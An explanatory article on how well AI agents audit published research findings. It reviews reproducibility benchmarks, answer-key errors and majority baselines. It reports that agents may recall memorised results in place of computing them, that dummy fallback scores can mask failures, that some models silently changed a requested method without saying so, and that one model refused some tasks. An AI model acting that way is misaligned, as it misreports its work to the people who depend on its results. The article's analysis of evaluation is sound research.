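# Can AI agents judge whether published findings are valid? How well they audit research, as distinct from running its code

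## What it means to audit a published finding

To audit a published finding is to check it against the evidence behind it and decide whether it is valid. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have done this by hand for years, usually with data and code that the original authors made public. The work is slow, and researchers now ask whether AI agents can do it instead.

The best agents of 2026 are very good at finding errors, but it is less clear how far one can trust the conclusions they draw from them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested automated error-checkers on policy evaluation research. The first reasoning models, from early 2025, caught around 30% of the errors. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% on tests with a single error each. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends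 Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow over the materials of 4,452 published economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy is any mismatch between a paper, its code, its data and the results of redoing the analysis. It can be as minor as a badly rounded decimal in an appendix or as serious as a mislabelled treatment group that invalidates the main result, so the count does not show how many articles reached wrong conclusions.

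In this field, an agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools in a loop. It opens a file, types a command or runs a piece of code, reads the result, and picks its next action. In an execution task, the agent's score depends on whether it gets the code to run and produce the expected output. An audit requires more, because code can run without errors and still compute something other than what the paper describes.

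Both jobs usually start from a reproduction package, meaning the data, code and instructions that authors release with a paper. A complete package holds the raw data, the scripts that clean them, the cleaned dataset, the analysis scripts, and a README that explains how the pieces fit together. Many packages lack some of these parts.

### Reproducible, robust, replicable and true

Suppose a paper reports that a training course raises wages by 5%, based on a survey of 2,000 workers. The finding is reproducible if someone else also gets 5% using the same data and methods. It is robust if the effect holds under other reasonable choices on the same data, such as leaving out the highest earners or adjusting for age. It is replicable if the same methods give a consistent result on new data, such as a second sample of workers.

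Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) use essentially these definitions in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, but usage varies. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) count robustness as one type of reproducibility, and they distinguish rerunning the original code from rewriting the analysis using only the paper's description.

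Replicability is a much more demanding test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The attempts produced statistically significant results in the original pattern for 151 claims (55.1%), although most replications had ample statistical power to detect an effect of the original size. Replication is also expensive, so FORRT's guide for researchers, *Planning and Conducting Reproductions and Replications*, advises checking reproducibility and robustness first. If a number came from a typing mistake, there is little point in collecting new data to test it.

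A finding can have any of these properties and still be false. If the code contains an error, for example, rerunning it reproduces the same wrong number. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents' verdicts on social science papers, cites a 2018 paper whose code set a skin colour variable to zero both for people the raw data identified as white and for people identified as "other". Anyone who ran that code would also have merged the two groups. When the reproducers fixed the error, the major findings changed significantly.

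Robustness and replicability offer more protection, though not a guarantee. If ambitious workers are more likely both to sign up for the training course and to earn more, every reasonable reanalysis of the survey may show an effect, and so may the next survey, even if the course raised no one's wages. Conversely, a finding that can't be reproduced because the raw data were lost may well be true.

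### The steps of a human audit

A human auditor reads the paper first, mainly to decide what to check. A long article may contain hundreds of numbers, and its conclusions rest on only some of them. The Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS) calls this stage scoping in its guide for reproducers. The reproducer records the claims, the tables and figures behind them, and the exact statistical specifications to examine. According to BITSS's *Assessment* chapter, the reproducer can check a whole table or only particular estimates within it. This choice limits the verdict, because an auditor who has checked two of nine tables has no grounds for judging the other seven.

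Next, the auditor takes stock of what is in the package and reads the code against the paper. The auditor checks, for example, whether the script drops the same observations that the authors report dropping, and whether the variable called "treated" really marks the people who took the course. How much the auditor can see depends on how close to the raw data the package starts, which social scientists rate on a ten-level scale. At level 1, there are no data and no code. At level 5, the analysis scripts turn a cleaned dataset into the published results, but the raw data are missing. At level 10, the results can be reproduced from the raw data.

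The gap between those last two levels can be wide. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an audit in which 67 teams examined 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Raw data were fully available for fewer than half of the articles, so in many cases nobody outside the original team could check how the authors had excluded participants or constructed variables, which are steps where it is easy to make errors.

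Running the code is the most mechanical step, and often an irritating one. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) lists common faults, including scripts that load files the authors never shared, file paths that exist only on the author's computer, and software libraries that the code uses without loading. Auditors tend to fix these and move on. Metacheck, a tool that uses ordinary programming and no AI, attempts to run the code and check its output against the manuscript. This suggests that running the code takes little judgement when a replication package is in good order.

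Next the auditor compares each reported result (a number, table or figure in the paper) with the reproduced result from the rerun. Some differences are trivial. In the Brodeur and Mikola project, teams found transcription problems in 13 studies, typically rounding errors or small numerical slips that did not affect the claims.

A mismatch still needs an explanation. The authors' code may be wrong, the paper may leave out a step, or the auditor may have misread the instructions. The software can also be responsible. One team in the same project reran an analysis in a different version of the original program and got noticeably different estimates. Human auditors can ask the authors for help, which an agent working alone with a folder of files cannot do. About 95% of the authors the project contacted replied, and around two thirds of the reproducers felt the exchange had improved their reports,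 often because the authors explained a variable or supplied missing data. Some disagreement remained for 23% of the articles.

After finding the problems in a paper, the auditor must decide how much each one matters before reaching a verdict. In the psychology audit, teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of articles. Of the flagged articles, 59.5% had only minor issues, which were unlikely to change how anyone would interpret the results. The other 40.5% had at least one problem that could affect an estimate, its statistical significance or its meaning.

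### The mass reproduction of 110 papers

The Institute for Replication, which organised both of these audits, is also a source of test papers for research on AI agents. For example, the 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues used had all passed its checks. Its best-known project, which Brodeur and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, covers 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The paper has 347 authors. Most of the reports came from "replication games", one-day events where small teams of researchers from the same subfield work on a paper they have picked from a shortlist. Teams also worked outside these events, spending an average of 13 active days in total, with very large variation, and wrote reports of about 19 pages.

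More than 85% of the papers were computationally reproducible, at level 5 or level 10 of the scale. In the robustness checks, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction when the teams made other reasonable analytical choices. Accounts based on the earlier working paper, such as IZA's *Major replication project re-analyzes over 100 economics and political science articles* (2024), may give slightly different numbers, since the robustness figure in that version was about 70%.

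The teams also found coding errors in 26 of the 110 studies, or just under 24%, not counting minor problems such as missing packages and broken file paths. Errors in control variables were the most common, followed by errors in the sample. Not all of the errors affected a paper's conclusions, but some were serious. In one case, the data contained a very large number of duplicated observations. In another, the code set the treatment variable incorrectly for many or all of the people in the study.

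A reproducible paper can still contain coding errors. More than 85% of the 110 papers were reproducible, so at most 16 were not. Even if all 16 had coding errors, at least ten of the 26 papers with errors must have been reproducible. Most of the 12 journals have data editors who run a paper's code before publication and confirm that the output resembles the article, but they do not look for coding errors.

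The 25% is probably an underestimate. Brodeur and colleagues expect this too, since reproducers may have missed errors and many packages lacked the raw data or the cleaning scripts. Nearly half of the reproducers were graduate students, and the more experienced teams found lower rates of robustness, perhaps because they knew where to look. The journals are also unusually strict about sharing data, so the high rate of reproducibility is probably an upper bound for these fields as a whole. In the psychology audit, 43.3% of articles had coding errors.

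Scoring an AI auditor requires a ground truth, a verdict or list of errors to compare its answers against, which usually comes from human experts like these. If the experts overlooked a problem, an agent that correctly reports it will lose marks.

### Recall and precision

Simple accuracy is a poor way to score an auditor. An agent that answered "no coding error" for all 110 papers, without opening a file, would be correct on 84 of them, or 76%, by the human count. Researchers call the score from always giving the most common answer the majority baseline, and an agent's accuracy means little unless it beats that baseline.

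Two other measures are more informative. Recall is the share of the real errors that an auditor finds. Precision is the share of the auditor's reported errors that are real. Suppose a paper contains 10 errors and an agent reports 12, of which 8 are real. The agent missed two errors, so its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. It also raised four false alarms, so its precision is 8 out of 12, or about 67%.

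An agent can usually improve either recall or precision by accepting a lower score on the other. If it reports 40 problems in the same paper and catches all 10 errors, its recall rises to 100%, but its precision drops to 25%, and somebody has to read 30 false alarms. An editor with a few hundred submissions may be worse off with such an agent than with none.

Recall is easier to measure than precision, at least in an experiment, because researchers can plant errors in a paper or its code and count how many the agent finds. To measure precision, a person also has to check any reported errors that nobody planted and work out whether each is a false alarm or a genuine mistake in the original. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's 99% figure is for recall. They measured precision on a different model, Codex 5.5, so the rate of false alarms that goes with that 99% is unknown.

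## How auditing differs from reproducing a paper in code

Suppose a paper claims that a training course raises wages by 5%, but its script accidentally drops everyone who was out of work after the course. An agent asked only to run the script and report the wage effect would be correct to answer "5%". An agent that is also given the paper and asked whether the claim is valid would fail the audit if it said yes because the script printed 5%.

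| | Execution task | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Code and data, or a description of what to build | The paper, its reproduction package and the claims to check |
| Output | A number, a reading from a figure, or working code | A verdict on the claims, with reasons |
| Ground truth | The output of a reference run, or the paper's own results | A verdict or error list from human experts |
| Success | The agent's output matches the reference | The agent's verdict matches the experts', on bad papers as well as good ones |

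The most important difference is what counts as ground truth. In an execution task, the agent is graded against the paper's results or the output of its code, so it can't get credit for showing that they are wrong. In an audit, the agent is supposed to question those results.

### What counts as correct in three benchmarks

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Three prominent benchmarks for scientific work, SciCode, CORE-Bench and PaperBench, each treat either published findings or the output of reference code as correct.

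*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can write scientific code. It splits 80 main problems from mathematics and the natural sciences into 338 subproblems. For each subproblem, the model reads a description of what a piece of code should do and writes the code. It gets no paper or reproduction package. The researchers compare the code's output with that of a solution that scientists wrote, and the model must get every subproblem right to solve a main problem. Some tests also use published results as the standard. For example, code that simulates a simple model of a magnet has to show an abrupt change of state at the temperature known from the physics literature. In July 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 4.6% of the main problems in the most realistic setting.

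By mid-2026 the leading models were all solving around 60% of SciCode's subproblems, and a new model sometimes scored no better than its predecessor. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this to the answer key. It checked all 65 problems in the test set and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused correct solutions to fail. In one problem, two sign conventions were equally valid, but the test accepted only one. In 33 cases the gold answer was wrong. After the benchmark was repaired, the scores of twelve recent models rose from 45–60% of subproblems to 84–98%. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 92.2% of the main problems with the help of background notes written by experts.

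Tian and colleagues had at least two scientists from the relevant field check each SciCode problem, and a scientist from another field read it for clarity. But 150 of the 192 harmful defects could be found only with specialist knowledge of the physics or mathematics, and a reviewer had to work out the right answer to confirm that a gold answer was wrong. Rerunning the gold solution would not have exposed the mistake, because the mistake came from that solution. Hu and colleagues in effect audited SciCode, which took different skills from the ones SciCode measures.

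*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the work of a human reproducer, because it uses real papers with their data and code. Its 90 papers come from computer science, social science and medicine, and all had packages on CodeOcean, a website that stores code together with the computing environment it needs. The agent answers questions about what the code produces, such as a neural network's accuracy after its tenth round of training. At the easy level, the agent gets the code's output and only has to find the answer in it. At the medium level, it gets a ready-made software environment and the command to run. At the hard level, it gets only the README and has to install the software and work out the command.

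To create the answer key, the researchers ran each package three times. Most of the 181 questions have a fixed answer. For the 17 whose answers vary from run to run, the agent's number must fall within a range calculated from the three runs. The agent must answer every question about a package correctly to get credit for the task.

The answer key therefore comes from the code, not the paper. If a paper's table reported an accuracy of 81% and the code printed 79%, the agent would get the mark for answering 79%, and no question would cover the difference. Siegel and colleagues say they wanted to measure whether agents could run the code, not whether the paper's results were correct, so they saw no need to include papers that don't reproduce.

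*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference, along with some clarifications from the papers' authors. The agent has to write all the code itself, without looking at the original code. Starace and colleagues call this replication, but the agent repeats the paper's own experiments, so it is closer to a reproduction that starts from the written description.

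When the agent has finished, the researchers run its code on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the outcome against a marking scheme that one of the paper's authors helped to write. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, each checking whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. Only 566 requirements, or about 7%, check for matching results, though requirements carry different weights. The others give partial credit for progress towards a match.

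One requirement in the marking scheme is that removing a certain component from a forecasting method should lower its average score in every setup. This requirement is based on the paper's reported result, so if that result were wrong, an agent that implemented the method correctly and got a different result would lose the mark. This could happen, since Starace and colleagues found that the code released with these papers was often incomplete or had bugs.

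An auditor needs to both match results and judge code, and PaperBench also offers a little evidence that judging code is harder. It compared its grading model, o3-mini, with human graders on five partial reproductions. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for deciding whether results matched the paper but only 0.72 for deciding whether code correctly implemented what the paper described. The model dates from early 2025, so newer ones may well have narrowed the gap.

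### When every paper reproduces

All 90 papers in CORE-Bench reproduce. An agent that gave every paper the verdict "it reproduces" would fail the benchmark, which requires specific numbers, but its verdicts would all be correct. No agent could beat this majority baseline of 100%.

An agent that always answered "it reproduces" would do much worse on a more typical set of papers than on CORE-Bench. Siegel and colleagues looked at the results of a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. Of the 28 papers that came with code and data, 18 were completely reproducible, so the agent would have been right 64% of the time. In a much larger finance project that they cite, 484 of 1,008 checks failed, so it would have been right 52% of the time. A perfect score on CORE-Bench can't show whether an agent would have noticed any of these failures.

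Benchmark developers have good practical reasons to leave out papers that fail to reproduce. Checking a single paper can take hours, and if a package is broken, it is hard to tell whether the agent or the package caused a failure. AI Snake Oil's launch post for the benchmark, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024), explains that the team used CodeOcean because papers there were likely to reproduce. Such papers allow a fair test of whether agents can run the code, but testing agents' verdicts also requires papers that fail. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that REPRO-Bench deliberately includes both strong and weak papers, while another benchmark, ReplicatorBench, tests whether claims hold on new data.

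### Running the authors' code in 2026

Agents have become much better at running code that works. In September 2024, the best agent on the hard level of CORE-Bench used GPT-4o and completed 21% of the tasks. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 completed 51% with the same scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions.

The scaffold mattered as much as the model. Princeton University's results page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42% with the original scaffold. The university's page on *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent, lists 78% for the same model with Claude Code as the scaffold. Some of the remaining errors were grading mistakes, and Aigazine reported that the score rose to 95% after human review. Sayash Kapoor, who helped create the benchmark, announced the result in a December 2025 post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.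 Princeton has since paused adding new models to its *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

Alizadeh and colleagues built a newer test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They ran each paper's replication package three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They based most of the benchmark's 221 tasks on these results, such as reporting a coefficient to three decimal places or naming the highest bar in a figure. They removed titles, author names and saved results from the packages, and the agents could not search the web.

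The researchers tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. They ran both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, with and without identifying details. Scores are averages over three runs, and an agent counts as reproducing a paper only if it gets every task on that paper right.

| Test | Claude Code, by task | Claude Code, by paper | Codex, by task | Codex, by paper |
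|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci-Repro-Bench | 93.4% | 78.0% | 62.1% | 35.8% |
| CORE-Bench social science, details visible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench social science, details removed | 88.9% | 81.0% | 76.5% | 69.0% |

SocSci-Repro-Bench has about four tasks per paper. If Claude Code's errors were spread randomly across tasks, it would get all four right on about 76% of papers, which is close to its actual 78.0%. The same calculation gives Codex about 15%, well below its actual 35.8%, so its errors must have been concentrated in particular papers. This is probably because Codex lost all the tasks for a paper when it couldn't get a package to run. It produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because it couldn't handle missing software or file paths from the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed every such problem by itself.

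Codex also made mistakes when the code did run, and about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Without an answer key, they would have looked just like the correct ones. The comparison between the two agents is slightly uneven because the researchers gave Codex extra guidance on fixing broken packages. Codex scored only 47.2% with the instructions that Claude Code received. Both models have since had several successors.

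Only ten of the 221 tasks have no reproducible answer, because the data are missing or restricted. The correct response to these is "No Data", and both agents got all ten right. Noticing that data are missing is useful in an audit, but it is simpler than finding an error, and the examples Alizadeh and colleagues give mention "No Data" as a possible answer. The benchmark has no task in which the data and code are complete but the published result is wrong. The researchers also excluded results that varied between runs, such as one that came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. This made the scoring cleaner, but a human auditor would have had to decide whether such a difference mattered.

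The drop on CORE-Bench is harder to interpret. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the perfect scores reflected both reproduction and information retrieval. A model that identifies a paper from its title may retrieve the results from its training data, or find clues to them, and so give the right answer without computing it.

This explanation is plausible, but the drop doesn't prove it. Codex never failed to run a package when the details were visible. Without them, it failed on 16.7% of the tasks, which would account for most of the 23.5 points it lost. These failures fit the retrieval explanation, because an agent that remembers a result doesn't need working code. But removing the details could also have made the packages harder to run. Removing names from files and folders can break scripts that refer to them, and a paper's title can help an agent work out what a confusing package is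 supposed to do.

The agents seem to have relied little on memory in SocSci-Repro-Bench. When the researchers asked them to identify the papers, Claude Code correctly gave the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of them, and Codex for none. Neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training data ended. The scores of 93.4% and 62.1% are therefore better evidence that the agents actually ran the code than the perfect scores on CORE-Bench are.

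The rerun matters for auditing because an auditor almost always knows which paper it is checking. If an agent recalls the published number from memory, its agreement with the paper is not evidence that the data support that number. Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents the full paper, which raised their overall scores slightly but made them worse at recognising missing data.

### Rebuilding an experiment from the paper

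Agents do much worse when they have to build the analysis themselves. The published PaperBench scores are now mostly of historical interest. In April 2025 the best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the marks. On a subset of three papers, OpenAI's o1 earned 26.6%. People with PhD-level training in machine learning earned 41.4% on the same subset after 48 hours, counting their best of three attempts at each paper.

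*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test that includes much newer models. It uses 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. For each one, the agent receives the paper, a description of the experiment to reproduce, and the software specialists use. It has to build a working simulation and submit the code. The evaluators then delete any results the agent has saved, run its code in a clean environment, and score only what that run produces.

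The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, averaged 59.08% with partial credit. A full reproduction required a score above 90%, which it reached on only 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 58.17% and reached that threshold on 12 tasks, although a weaker model handled the tasks it refused. For 71 of the papers, none of the ten agents managed a full reproduction. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the grading and was also one of the ten agents tested, so small differences in rank may not mean much.

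Wu and colleagues scored three stages separately. The ten agents averaged 62.73% for modelling (setting up the right system with the right parameters), 61.83% for execution and 42.91% for validation. Validation here means analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim, not asking whether the claim is true. Agents scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution in 304 attempts, but only 53 of those attempts ended in a full reproduction.

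One task was to simulate an eight-element smartphone antenna. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both got the specialist software to run and matched several of the paper's secondary measurements, but neither reproduced the main result, which concerned how well the antenna works at its intended frequency. GPT-6 Astra had recorded a critical length in its files but didn't use it in the simulated antenna. The software didn't report an error because the simulated design was a valid antenna, even though it differed from the one in the paper.

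PaperBenchX differs from SocSci-Repro-Bench mostly in what the agent receives. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code had the original scripts, which already contained nearly all the analytical decisions. In PaperBenchX, the agent has to make many of those decisions itself, using a paper that leaves things out. The repaired version of SciCode shows a milder form of the same effect. When Hu, Deng and colleagues withheld the experts' background notes, GPT-5.5 fell from solving 90.6% of the main problems to 65.6%. PaperBenchX and SocSci-Repro-Bench also differ in subject, software and the strictness of scoring, so the gap between 93% and 14% doesn't measure the effect of losing the code alone.

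These failures limit what an agent can conclude from a mismatch. Before admitting a task to PaperBenchX, experts reproduced the claim in the same software, which took about ten hours per task. So when an agent's numbers disagreed with the paper's, the evaluators could be fairly sure that the agent was wrong. An agent auditing a new paper has no expert reproduction to rely on. If GPT-6 Astra had treated every incomplete reproduction as evidence against the paper, it would have rejected 80 claims that experts had reproduced.

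Some of these mistakes would be easy to attribute to the paper being audited. One SciCode problem explicitly asks for a non-standard version of a numerical method. Without the background notes, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all used the textbook version instead and didn't mention the change. An auditor that made the same switch would get a different result from the published one, and could easily report, wrongly, that the paper contained an error.

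## The four-level verdict in REPRO-Bench and what its scores mean

When an agent's numbers disagree with a paper's, either may be wrong. REPRO-Bench tests whether agents can tell which. Hu and colleagues, a different team from the one that repaired SciCode, released it in July 2025. The agent reads a social science paper, examines its reproduction package and scores the paper from 1 to 4. Human reproducers had already investigated every paper, so the agent's score can be compared with their verdict.

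### The papers and the task

Of the benchmark's 112 papers, 92 come from the mass reproduction of economics and political science that Brodeur and colleagues led. Most of those papers held up well, so Hu and colleagues added 20 with known problems. Eleven came from the Institute for Replication's 2024 discussion papers that had identified errors in data or code. Seven were papers that journals had retracted because of errors. The last two came from Twitter, where critics had posted links to full reports and code.

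Every paper in REPRO-Bench needed a public reproduction package and a thorough public report by social science experts. Hu and colleagues also required the README or the report to state that the reproduction takes less than two hours, so the benchmark leaves out analyses that run for days.

For each paper, the agent gets the PDF, the package and a list of the major findings to check. The average paper is 29 pages long, with a package of 142 files totaling 4.2 GB. The list has five findings on average, each a table, a figure or a result stated in the text. Hu and colleagues copied these lists from the human reports. For a paper on land reform in El Salvador, for example, the reproducers had redone Table 5 and Figure 6, so the agent has to check those two items. The agent therefore skips the scoping stage, in which a human auditor decides what to examine.

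The agent can run any command and install software. Its final answer is a single whole number, which it must save in a specified folder under a specified file name. It doesn't have to give reasons, so an agent that gives a paper a 2 because of an error it has imagined gets the same mark as one that found the real error.

### The four levels

| Score | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The major findings are irreproducible | 20 |
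| 2 | The code has minor inconsistencies or errors that don't change the major findings | 36 |
| 3 | The analysis is right, but there are minor problems in how the paper reports it | 8 |
| 4 | The major findings are fully reproducible | 48 |

The faults behind a 2 or a 3 can be tiny. A paper on public attitudes to the treaty banning nuclear weapons scored 2. Its reproducers found no major coding errors but noticed that the code treated missing values of the gender variable inconsistently. Another paper, on social class and unethical behaviour, scored 3. It reports a value of 3.9, but the exact value is 3.848456, which rounds to 3.8. The reproducers suspected that someone had rounded it first to 3.85 and then to 3.9.

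Only a score of 1 means that the data and code fail to support the paper's main results. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 all mean that they support those results, with or without minor problems. Even a score of 4 does not measure whether the results are robust or true.

The lead author assigned the scores by reading each human report and choosing a level. The rest of the five-person team, which included a legal expert, then checked the choices until everyone agreed. Hu and colleagues consider the task objective because the reports usually make clear what the reproducers found.

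The scores still depend on how closely the reproducers looked and what they chose to report. If the team that checked the nuclear treaty paper had not mentioned the gender variable, the paper would presumably have a score of 4, and an agent that answered 2 would be marked wrong.

### The results from July 2025

Hu and colleagues tested three existing agents, all using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. SWE-Agent is designed to fix software bugs, AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent comes from the team behind CORE-Bench. The researchers stopped an agent if it spent more than $4 on a paper. Average costs were between $1.20 and $2.03.

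Accuracy on REPRO-Bench is the share of the 112 papers that the agent scores exactly right. CORE-Agent reached 21.4% and AutoGPT 20.5%. SWE-Agent reached only 1.8%, mostly because it gave no usable answer, but also because it tended to save its file in the wrong folder. Accepting files from other folders raised its accuracy to 10.7%.

All three agents did better on packages written in R than on those written in Stata, a commercial statistics program popular with economists. Hu and colleagues attribute this to R's wider use, which gives language models more R code to learn from. They also found that packages with several data formats were no harder than packages with one. They give the agents' average accuracy as 54% with one format and 52% with several, which can't be right, since no agent scored above 21.4% overall. These figures match the sum of the three agents' accuracies, so the true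 averages are about 18% and 17%, which still support the conclusion.

The researchers then built a fourth agent, REPRO-Agent, by adding instructions to CORE-Agent. They told it to work in four phases: read the materials, inspect the code, run the scripts, and compare the results with the paper. They warned it about common traps, such as Stata writing error messages to a log file instead of the screen. They also told it to save a dummy score at the start and replace it later with a considered one. Accuracy rose to 36.6%.

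We can convert the published percentages into numbers of papers and then work out how often each agent was right when it gave a valid answer. Hu and colleagues don't report the figures in the last column.

| Agent (all GPT-4o, July 2025) | Papers with a valid answer | Correct answers | Accuracy on all 112 papers | Accuracy on papers answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent (adjusted) | 22 | 12 | 10.7% | 55% |
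| AutoGPT | 68 | 23 | 20.5% | 34% |
| CORE-Agent | 52 | 24 | 21.4% | 46% |
| REPRO-Agent | 104 | 41 | 36.6% | 39% |

Hu and colleagues stress that CORE-Agent did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four options. But a random guesser answers every question, while CORE-Agent gave a valid answer for only 52 papers (46.4%). It was right on 24 of those, whereas random guessing would be right on about 13. Its below-chance score therefore partly reflects missing answers, which are a real failing in an auditor but a different one from poor judgement.

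By the same calculation, REPRO-Agent's improvement looks less impressive. It gave answers for twice as many papers as CORE-Agent, and got 17 more right and 35 more wrong. A smaller share of its answers were correct, although the additional papers may have been harder.

Some of REPRO-Agent's answers may not have been judgements, because if the agent saved a dummy score and then got stuck, the dummy score became its verdict. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *PaperRepro* that this kind of fallback can hide failures and produce unreliable scores. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the 104 answers were dummy scores.

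### What an agent would score by always answering 4

Random guessing is also too easy a standard. Since 48 of the 112 papers have a score of 4, an agent that always answered 4 would be right on 42.9% of them. Hu and colleagues don't mention this majority baseline, but it is higher than the accuracy of every agent in their paper. Always answering 4 would have got seven more papers right than REPRO-Agent did.

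In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published better results with PaperRepro, which also uses GPT-4o but divides the work between several specialised agents. It gave a valid answer for every paper and reached an accuracy of 44.6%, which they describe as a 21.9% relative improvement on REPRO-Agent. It judged 50 papers correctly, two more than the majority baseline.

Even those two papers are doubtful, because PaperRepro had two attempts at every paper. Zhang and colleagues ran every experiment twice and fell back on the first result if both were wrong. This implies that PaperRepro's score for a paper counted as correct if either attempt was right. Under that rule, picking scores at random would succeed about 44% of the time, while always answering 4 would gain nothing from a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues took the older agents' scores from the original paper, which doesn't mention second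 attempts.

### Correcting the answer key

While studying PaperRepro's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues found two papers with scores between 2 and 4 even though their packages lacked necessary data or software. They then checked all 112 papers against the public reports and packages, and found problems with 13.

In six of the 13 cases, the list of findings included items that nothing in the package could produce. The researchers removed those items and kept the scores. In three cases, the human report described a problem with a result that wasn't on the agent's list, so an agent that checked only the listed findings could not have found it. In the remaining four, the score contradicted the evidence. The researchers changed the scores for all seven papers in the last two groups.

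If the corrections are right, a perfect auditor could have scored at most 93.8% on the original benchmark. This limit hardly matters when the best system scores 44.6%, but it would matter a lot when comparing two agents that both scored around 90%. SciCode had the same problem on a larger scale.

Of the 112 papers in the corrected version, REPRO-Bench-S, 22 have a score of 1, 30 have a 2, nine have a 3 and 51 have a 4. Always answering 4 would now be right 45.5% of the time. PaperRepro's accuracy rose to 50.9%, or 57 papers, which is six more than always answering 4 would get right. A different selection of papers could erase that lead.

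PaperRepro gained seven papers from the corrections, while CORE-Agent gained two and AutoGPT and SWE-Agent gained one each. The team that corrected the answer key also built PaperRepro, and its failures first led them to the errors. They reviewed every paper, not just the ones it got wrong, and some changes must have made scores stricter, since the number of papers with a score of 1 went up. Still, it would be useful for another team to check the corrections.

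### Accuracy at each level

Overall accuracy doesn't show how an agent audits. On the original benchmark, PaperRepro has almost the same overall accuracy as always answering 4, but the two approaches behave very differently.

| Correct score | Papers | Always answering 4 | PaperRepro (GPT-4o, March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 85% |
| 2 | 36 | 0% | 14% |
| 3 | 8 | 0% | 11% |
| 4 | 48 | 100% | 56% |
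| All papers | 112 | 42.9% | 44.6% |

(The 11% is slightly odd, because one correct answer out of eight would be 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues may have worked from a copy of the benchmark with nine papers at that level.)

An agent that always answers 4 never catches a bad paper. PaperRepro caught 17 of the 20 papers whose findings failed, a recall of 85%, but it also wrongly failed enough sound papers that this figure overstates how well it audits.

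Zhang and colleagues report that PaperRepro gave a score of 2, 3 or 4 to 65.2% of the 92 papers that deserved one. It must have given the other 32 a score of 1, usually because it couldn't get the package to run properly. In total it gave 49 papers a 1, and only 17 of them deserved it, a precision of about 35%. A journal editor who challenged every paper with a score of 1 would have been wrong about 32 of them.

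An agent can also easily get high recall at level 1 by accident. One that could not run any code, and treated every failed run as a failed paper, would score 100% at that level. Accuracy on failed papers is therefore informative only alongside accuracy on sound ones.

Many users would care more about whether the findings failed than about the exact score. PaperRepro answered that yes-or-no question correctly for 77 of the 112 papers (69%). An agent that passed every paper would be right on 92 (82%) without finding any bad research, so total accuracy is as misleading with two levels as it is with four.

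PaperRepro did worst on papers at levels 2 and 3, most of which it scored 1 or 4. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the three older agents, which did better on papers at the ends of the scale than in the middle. An agent that identified all 20 failed papers and gave every other paper a 4 would be right on 68 of the 112. To do better, it would have to notice problems like the double rounding and the gender variable.

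Zhang and colleagues also sorted the papers in REPRO-Bench-S by how hard their packages are to run. An easy package has clear instructions and needs minor changes to at most two files. A hard one has unclear instructions, needs changes to more than four files, or produces so many outputs that it is difficult to match them to findings. The most common score differs between these groups, so each has its own majority baseline, which can be calculated from the label counts.

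| Package | Papers | Most common score | Majority baseline | PaperRepro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28 | 4 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 36 | 4 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Hard | 48 | 2 | 37.5% | 33.3% |

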